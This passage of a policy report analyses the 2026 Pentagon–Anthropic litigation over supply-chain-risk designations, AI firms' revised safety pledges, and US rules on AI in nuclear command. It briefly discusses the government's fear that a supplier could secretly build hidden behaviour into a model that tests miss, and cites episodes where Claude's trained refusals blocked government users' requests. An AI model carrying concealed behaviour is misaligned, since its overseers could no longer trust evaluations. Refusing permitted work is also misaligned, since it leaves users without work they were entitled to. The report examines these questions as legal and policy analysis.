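Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which was suing, so he had reason to play down its power. But the government offered no evidence to contradict him, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing. The Pentagon also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In a later filing, the government said real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

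The testimony also conflicts with thezvi's description of Anthropic's classifiers and on-site monitoring. The testimony is better evidence because Ramasamy gave it under oath and the government had a strong incentive to challenge it.

Ramasamy's evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it should worry anyone who was relying on the company's red lines. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to a weapon that fired without human approval, the model's training might have led it to refuse, but Anthropic did not claim that training would enforce the policy. The company would not have known whether the model had refused, and would probably have learned of the breach only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

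The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly building in behaviour that reflected the company's moral views. This concern has some technical basis, because tests only sample what a model does and can miss behaviour that appears under rare conditions. At a hearing on 30 July, Justice Department lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. However, the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other opaque models. Its case against Anthropic therefore rested on distrust of the company.

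### The two statutes

The Pentagon used two laws that look similar but define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
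| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth found under both statutes that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also declared an urgent national security interest under section 4713 to justify acting at once.

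Neither designation was as broad as Hegseth's post of 27 February. The government conceded that no statute let him bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, reports that the Justice Department also made two concessions about section 3252: contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and they could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The second concession is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a sabotaged model could put flaws into the code it wrote.

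### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including the central one, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth accused the company in his post of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump and Hegseth had also announced the punishment before officials had prepared any written risk assessment.

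Lin found other signs that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to keep supplying the Pentagon, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She also cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos.

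Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly, and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure. Lin also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

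This was a large victory for Anthropic, but it did not secure the restrictions themselves. Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, and her order does not require it to accept any term or buy any product. A supplier that argues in public about a use restriction has some protection from retaliation but no right to a contract that contains the restriction.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

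The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

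Katsas and Rao formed the majority on 25 September. The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that, in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must refer to hostile acts. The majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to a law firm's summary in The National Law Review. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

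The two designations could have different outcomes because their statutes set different requirements. Section 3252 requires an adversary and an act of subversion, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic did not meet those requirements. Section 4713 covers any person who might manipulate a product. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

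The courts also read some of the same facts differently. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned that use in a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection. Neither episode looks like sabotage, but the majority's reading of section 4713 does not require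 sabotage.

The rulings differed most sharply on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority fairly pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy and kept negotiating, but this does not explain why Michael's memo cited the press coverage as a reason for the designation. The rulings do not formally contradict each other, because Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

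The majority was also more deferential on procedure, accepting that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable because checking every system that used Claude would have been slow and costly. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

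Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should take its meaning from them, so that it covers only deceptive or subversive manipulation. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

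Her reading seems better, mainly because it is hard to see what the majority's would exclude. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to a quotation in Anthropic's petition for rehearing. All training arranges how a model will operate, so every AI supplier manipulates its product in this sense. The National Law Review gives more ordinary examples, such as an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, or a developer that can send out software updates. The statute's other requirements might still limit its reach, but the court deferred to Hegseth on those as well.

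On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court (en banc). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

A week later, 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief in support, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan and former intelligence chief Avril Haines. They argued that the designation was a pretext for retaliation, that the ruling would apply nationwide because no other court can review such designations, and that the Pentagon had never considered the risks of the two capabilities it was demanding (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider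 decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The last point is easy to overlook because the litigation concerned whether Anthropic was dangerous, not whether AI should run lethal weapons unsupervised.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided. Full-court rehearings are rare, though a divided panel and a new reading of a statute improve the chances somewhat.

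### What this means for a supplier's restrictions

While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that trains a restriction into its model takes a particular legal risk, because the majority treated the training that produces refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier. This is a problem for anyone hoping that companies will prevent misuse. OpenAI's safety stack also relies on training that produces refusals, although the Pentagon has not treated OpenAI as a risk.

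A restriction that exists only on paper is safer because it leaves the product unchanged, but it may still carry some risk. The majority relied on what Anthropic might do to Claude in future, and a company that insists on a written limit gives the Pentagon reason to suspect that it will later train its model to follow that limit.

Designation also affects a supplier's business beyond its own Pentagon contracts, because other contractors are barred from using the excluded product in performing theirs. It is unclear how far this ban reaches. The National Law Review asks whether it would cover an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid the question. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It is large enough to fight two lawsuits over the measures, but a smaller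 company that wanted to keep its model out of nuclear warning systems might well give up the clause prohibiting that use when first threatened with designation.

Lin's ruling offers some protection against a punishment as broad as the one in February, if it survives appeal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. An appeal against Lin's earlier temporary injunction was already on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

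Neither court decided whether the two disputed uses would be lawful, or whether Claude could perform them safely. Both cases concerned a company that refused to sign, so the judges did not have to consider what a supplier could do if the Pentagon accepted a restriction and then broke it. Hegseth's other threat, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, also remains untested. If that proved lawful, a supplier might be unable to protect its restrictions even by refusing to sign.

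## Company pledges, replaceable suppliers and terms written by the government

A supplier can refuse to sign, as Anthropic did, but a refusal prevents a dangerous use only if the company keeps to its position and the Pentagon cannot get the same thing from another supplier. Neither condition looks secure, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all rewritten public safety pledges since January 2024, and the Pentagon now has eight suppliers besides Anthropic for its classified networks.

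### Three pledges and what replaced them

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then dropped the words "military and warfare" without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new text told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

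OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later said it also wanted to do some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Army Technology, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects. That uncertainty is a fair reason to add an exception for cyber defence, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the whole ban.

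The change matters for nuclear command because the old ban covered military uses such as a missile-warning centre, while software that sorts sensor reports is not obviously a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the new focus on weapons left room for supporting "operational infrastructures", and that it made little sense to separate a weapon from the command and control around it. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer, said the new policy stressed legality over safety, and pointed out that much military activity is lawful. How much the old ban achieved is uncertain, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

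Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google's *AI Principles* ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. They also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed both promises. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law.

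In *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post from the same day, two executives cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it and that companies and governments should together build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the promises Google had just dropped, and when AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the news agency to the post, Fortune (2025) reported. A letter to Google published by Senator Markey's office called the new language vague.

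Google's old pledge was narrower than OpenAI's. The principal purpose of warning software is to detect missiles, so Google could probably have supplied it in 2018 without breaking that pledge. Google's new promise of human oversight is not limited to weapons, but the company decides what oversight is "appropriate".

Anthropic's pledge covered building and releasing models, not what customers did with them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set precautions for each level of dangerous capability and promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet them. In May 2025, it still promised to pause training in some circumstances until the required security was in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also interprets the original policy as a commitment to pause.

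On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made that commitment conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, every serious competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy does not require a delay in other cases. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not oblige it to do so.

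Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a post on the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that a single company might be unable to take the strictest precautions. These difficulties are serious, but in 2023 the company had rejected a similar argument, writing in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

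Safety pledges can affect what AI companies do, even when the companies don't keep all of them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude such pledges are worthless. But Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it put into service in May 2025. Anthropic changed this pledge on the day Hegseth met Amodei, and two days later it publicly refused to give up its two military restrictions, so a company that abandons one commitment may evidently still accept serious consequences to keep another.

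The three companies differed in how open they were about their changes. Anthropic published its reasons and kept the old versions online, while OpenAI's change came to light because a journalist noticed it. But none of them needed anyone else's permission. The people these pledges were meant to protect had no contract to enforce, unlike a customer, who can sue if a contract is broken.

### Eight suppliers for "lawful operational use"

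On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The companies will put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon gave four frontier AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. Anthropic, one of those four, was not included in the May 2026 agreements.

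The Pentagon expects the new systems to combine data, improve situational awareness and "augment warfighter decision-making". These are decision-support functions, and the announcement neither includes nor excludes nuclear work.

The announcement also mentions no limits on use beyond the law. OpenAI has its February clauses, with the weaknesses already discussed. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as one for "lawful use" and stressed interoperability and choice. The announcement does not indicate whether Google's contract includes the company's 2025 principles, or whether Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Reflection or SpaceX kept any restrictions. Some of these companies may have negotiated unpublished terms. If so, outsiders cannot judge what those terms cover, and most people who might notice a breach will not know the terms exist.

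Breaches are harder to notice when a system is heavily used. The Pentagon reports that over 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months. They entered tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). Even a supplier with full access to the logs would have to rely on software to search that much activity.

### The terms the government now writes

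The government increasingly writes its own terms instead of negotiating over a supplier's usage policy. The most important example is Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, issued in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. It applies directly to military purchases, including those for the nuclear forces.

The memo instructs the Pentagon's own buyers, so a supplier is bound only once it signs a contract containing the term. But the memo makes restrictions harder for suppliers to obtain, because an official who might have accepted one now needs a way around an order from the secretary. Suppliers can still negotiate some terms, as OpenAI did when it obtained its surveillance amendment in March, two months after the memo. A later secretary could withdraw the memo as easily as Hegseth issued it, although contracts already signed would keep their terms until the parties changed them.

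The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, took longer over its own clause. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) traces three versions:

| Version | Main features |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Expansive duties for suppliers, including restrictions on components that foreign entities develop or control |
| June 2026 | Looser restrictions on foreign technology; separate duties for four kinds of company; coverage whenever a language model processes government data |
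| September 2026 | Coverage only where a language model is a material part of the purchase and handles government data directly; more protection for suppliers' intellectual property |

The final version of the clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October. It bars suppliers from using government data to train models for unrelated purposes. Suppliers have 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect that data, or a material violation of the clause once they know of it. These duties protect the government's data, but they do not require an agency to tell the supplier that an official has misused the model.

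The final version does, however, leave metadata and system logs out of its definition of the government's "data outputs", which may make it easier for a supplier to keep records of how customers use its service and check them for misuse.

The GSA clause probably does not govern the eight classified agreements, which the Pentagon made itself. It could still apply to some military purchases, because GSA plans to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that military offices can order from. An office that buys a writing assistant through the schedule may get the clause, but a command that connects a model to missile-warning data is far more likely to use a Pentagon contract.

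The Pentagon has issued guidance that does apply to its own purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, sent it on 20 October to buyers in the Army, Navy, Air Force, several commands and the defence agencies. The Air Force and Navy buy most of the equipment for US nuclear forces, so the guidance covers those purchases. It implements President Trump's 2025 order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Buyers must comply with the order, but they may adapt the template language to the risk of each purchase.

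The templates call for suppliers to document how their models meet these principles. As Harper describes them, they do not cover what the military may use a model for. But Trump's order requires that a model "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". That would be useful in a warning centre, where a ranking of possible launches should show how little separates the first from the sixth. A buyer could test for this by feeding the model contradictory sensor reports and checking whether it flags the conflict.

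The neutrality principle might be used against a supplier's restrictions. The order bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump's example was diversity policy, not weapons, but officials have already called Anthropic's position "virtue-signaling" and could try to describe a trained refusal to select targets the same way.

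### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose the Pentagon wants a model for a use that a careful supplier would refuse. It could ask nine companies, including Anthropic, and needs only one to agree. If each company independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | All refuse, one supplier | All refuse, three suppliers | All refuse, nine suppliers |
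|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

Nine fairly principled companies would therefore block the use less than half the time. Each would have to refuse almost 99 times in 100 to give a 90 per cent chance that all nine refuse.

These figures may even overstate how likely the companies are to refuse, since a supplier that has signed for all lawful uses has agreed in advance to anything the law permits. It may never learn of a particular use or get a chance to refuse it. For such a supplier, the probability in the table describes what it would do when negotiating the contract.

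The assumption of independence is also wrong. NVIDIA backs Reflection, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's software. Oracle and Amazon Web Services largely sell computing services on which other companies' models run, so the nine suppliers do not make nine separate decisions about nine separate models. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of refusing but the links between their decisions are unknown, the chance that all nine refuse could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if they always decide alike, and 10 per cent if no two ever both accept, because the nine 10 per cent chances of acceptance then add up to a 90 per cent chance that one company accepts.

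Some uses would push all the companies towards refusing. Staff and lawyers at every company would probably object to a model that launched missiles by itself, for example. But a war or a threat of designation could make all the companies more willing to accept at the same time. When one company refuses, it also leaves more business for the others. OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it.

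The companies might try to solve this by agreeing to refuse together, but US competition law is an obstacle. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies would have a better argument, since they would not be asking for money. Good motives may not be enough, though, because in 1978 the Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that it protected public safety.

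Companies can still adopt the same restriction separately, or lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. A company can also make its conduct depend on what others do without a joint agreement, as Anthropic did by promising to match its competitors' safety measures if all of them have strong ones. None of the nine companies is known to have made a similar promise about nuclear uses. Exchanging such promises in private might look much like a forbidden agreement.

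A company's refusal matters more when no other model can do the job. If the company is 90 per cent likely to refuse, the use is then 90 per cent likely to be prevented. Claude was close to this position in March 2026, when it was the only frontier model running on classified networks, according to *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (Minevich, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes a company veto. But many dangerous uses do not need the best model. Several suppliers' models could probably sort 40 possible launches into a list, and the Pentagon might accept one that did it badly. In that case, the refusal would leave the Pentagon with a worse model and could make an error more likely.

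Open-weight models make refusal by suppliers even less effective. Their makers publish the numerical parameters, or weights, so a buyer can run a copy on its own machines. DW describes Reflection as a maker of "powerful open-source AI". A licence may restrict how such a model is used, but the maker cannot withhold a copy that the Pentagon already has. If an open-weight model can perform a task well enough, the chance that every supplier effectively refuses is close to zero, even if all the other companies refuse.

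The government could also train its own model, and no outside company would then have any say in its use. This would be expensive, and the military would have to compete with the companies for researchers and chips. But the model would not have to match those of the leading companies, and the government could train an open-weight model further on military data, which costs much less than starting from scratch.

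### What a refusal can still do

A refusal can delay the Pentagon even when another supplier eventually accepts. If the Pentagon asked nine suppliers in turn, and each refused with probability 0.9, it would approach about six on average before one accepted or the list ran out. If that probability were 0.5, it would approach about two. Each approach takes time, and a new model needs testing, connections to existing software and staff who know its faults.

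Replacing a supplier can take months. The Pentagon had six months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, even though OpenAI's deal was already signed. Minevich sees a contradiction in calling a company dangerous while continuing to use its product. The delay suggests that the military could not quickly replace a model its staff relied on. In six months, testers might find a serious flaw in the planned use, or Congress might ask about it.

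The next refusal by a supplier will probably delay the Pentagon for less time. The Pentagon says it is building an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier's product. With eight suppliers approved for the same networks, it can ask them all at once and switch to whichever agrees. This is sensible purchasing, and it protects the military if a supplier fails or a model is faulty. But it also makes a supplier's objection easier to ignore, because in a crisis the replacement may already be running.

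The government may find it harder to suppress the publicity from a supplier's refusal than to replace the supplier. Anthropic's refusal led to a national argument over "any lawful use" terms, and its lawsuits made internal emails and memos public. The backlash against OpenAI's deal led to a tighter surveillance clause, which neither company's private negotiations had produced. Voters and lawmakers could respond because they knew what the disagreement was about. But a dispute over a nuclear planning tool could be classified from the start, and a supplier that declined the work might not be allowed to say why, or even that it had been asked.

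## US law on AI and nuclear launch

An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whether or not any supplier objected. So far Congress has enacted a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a stronger measure, a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but the bill containing it had not passed by early December.

### Policy, statement and prohibition

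Directive 3000.09, the 2023 Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The people who build and command each weapon largely decide what counts as "appropriate". The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

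The Pentagon can change such policies on its own, sometimes without telling the public. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on choosing targets. It has not released the new text, which envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A president can change policy just as quickly. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that Trump issued a memo on 5 June replacing a 2024 national security memorandum "and associated guidance". The 2024 guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memo may contain its own nuclear rule, but the prohibitions Edwards lists concern censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. If there is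 no replacement, one of the government's most explicit rules on AI and nuclear use lasted about 20 months.

The memo also orders an update to Directive 3000.09 to keep up with advances in AI. It tells the Pentagon to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which would allow very little human involvement if the chain of command approved. According to Small Wars Journal, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how the new version would protect Americans and their troops, and argued that it would put more civilians at risk. In late July, Tan (2026) still argued for updated definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, on the grounds that nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

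Congress declared in section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal 2025 that, as a matter of US policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in the AGORA database of AI laws). Only Congress can repeal this, so it is more durable than a directive. But "should" expresses a goal, and courts generally do not treat a statement of policy as an enforceable command.

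The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the text is enacted, neither the Pentagon nor the president could lawfully drop the ban without another act of Congress.

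The committee would write the directive's phrase into law for the use of force in general. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association calls the nuclear ban categorical, so this qualifier presumably does not apply to it. The committee's text gives the phrase some content by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

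The committee's proposal also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. It mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026), on human judgment in the use of force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language for its draft. Members of both parties had proposed a similar launch ban in 2023.

### Four uses of AI

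The table applies the three rules to four things a military might ask AI to do.

| Use of AI | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1638 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Requires "appropriate" human judgment | Conflicts with stated policy | Prohibited |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Applies only if the software is part of a weapon system | No specific rule | Allowed with "appropriate" human judgment |
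| Classifying a missile warning | Outside its scope | No specific rule | Outside the launch ban |
| Drafting options for the president | Outside its scope | No specific rule | Outside the launch ban |

The Senate text clearly covers a model that decides by itself to fire, but it is less clear about a launch the president orders in advance. Suppose the president signs an order in peacetime to launch a set of missiles if sensors report nuclear explosions in three US cities, and software carries out the order. The Pentagon could argue that a human made the decision and the software only executed it. Section 1638 fits this case better because it calls for human actions "in execution" of the president's decisions, but it isn't binding. A law with the committee's ban and a binding version of section 1638 would cover both the decision to launch and its execution.

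The committee's ban also covers only starting the use of nuclear weapons, so software that wrongly blocked an order to stand down would not violate it. Section 1638 again comes closer to covering this case, since its safeguards include "the validation of communications from command authorities".

The general standard for force probably requires some human judgment about targets, but an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes might satisfy it. If the planning software counts as a covered system, the requirement to record its logic would help investigators afterwards.

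The launch ban does not cover warning software. If an AI model produced a false alarm like the one in 1979 and the president ordered a launch in response, the president would still have made the decision. Section 1638 even lists the security of early-warning networks as one of the things AI could improve, though it calls for "particular care".

Similarly, a model drafting options for the president might list three ways to retaliate and leave out waiting for confirmation. The president could still wait, but might not think of it with only a few minutes to choose. None of the three rules requires the list to include waiting.

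### What Gillibrand's bill would add

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further on 2 June, introducing the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee left this ban out.

The ban would close the largest gap in the second row of the table. The choice of targets affects how many people die and how an enemy responds. A nuclear strike on a capital's command bunkers is much more likely than one on an isolated missile field to convince the enemy's leaders that they must use their weapons or lose control of them. If a model picks the targets and the president approves the plan as a whole, the model has made much of the decision before a human sees the plan.

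Gillibrand's bill would also control who may put AI into service. It classes AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch as "high-consequence". That classification would be unnecessary if the ban covered every such use, so the ban may have exceptions, or the classification may be meant as a second safeguard. For any high-consequence use, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to certify in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system, reviewed its legality and planned for its failure.

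The Pentagon would then have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed that category of AI. In "extraordinary circumstances" it could wait until 48 hours after deployment. The notice would identify the people accountable for the system's decisions. It would also give Congress a chance to object to a classified use that no supplier or journalist knew about. But the requirement applies to the first deployment in a category, so a later, riskier system in the same category might not need a new notice.

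It is unclear whether warning software would count. The bill's definitions give "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" as an example of a high-consequence application, but the list of categories that the secretary must designate does not include nuclear command in general. A secretary could therefore cite the list to exclude a tool that ranks missile detections. Software that drafts strike options would be harder to exclude, because the list includes target recommendation for lethal operations.

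### The case against rigid limits

Military planners' main argument against strict rules is speed. The revised targeting doctrine says the pace of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If the law required an officer to approve each shot, a ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles would have to break the law or risk the ship. The phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment is vague partly because the right level differs between a defensive gun and a bomber.

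The other difficulty is definitions, which affect Gillibrand's ban more than the committee's. Her bill uses an existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Planners have used computers for decades to match warheads with targets, and some of that software might meet the definition. A targeting ban could therefore force the military to give up tools it understands well, unless Congress defined "selecting a target" more precisely. Congress might take years to correct a bad definition, while the Pentagon can correct one in a directive within weeks.

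These arguments are much weaker against the launch ban. Defending a ship does not require letting a machine decide on nuclear war, and the commanders responsible for the weapons have said repeatedly that they would not allow a machine to make that decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that is so, the ban would change almost nothing for the military today. The military might still object that Congress should not rule out an option for every future president, but an option to delegate this decision seems more dangerous than useful.

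The doctrine itself warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. Clear statutory rules would be one way to do so.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it a convenient place for new military rules. The Senate committee approved its version, *S. 4784* (2026), by 18 votes to 9. Gillibrand and Kelly both voted against it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), even though it contained parts of Kelly's proposal. The bill also covers many other subjects, including missile submarines and cut flowers, so their votes don't necessarily mean they opposed its AI provisions.

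A dispute unrelated to AI then held up the bill in the Senate. On 14 July, senators voted 50–46 to begin debate, but the motion needed 60 votes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the war in Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed the House version because of the war, and that House Republicans arranged to attach a contentious voter identification bill to it before sending it to the Senate.

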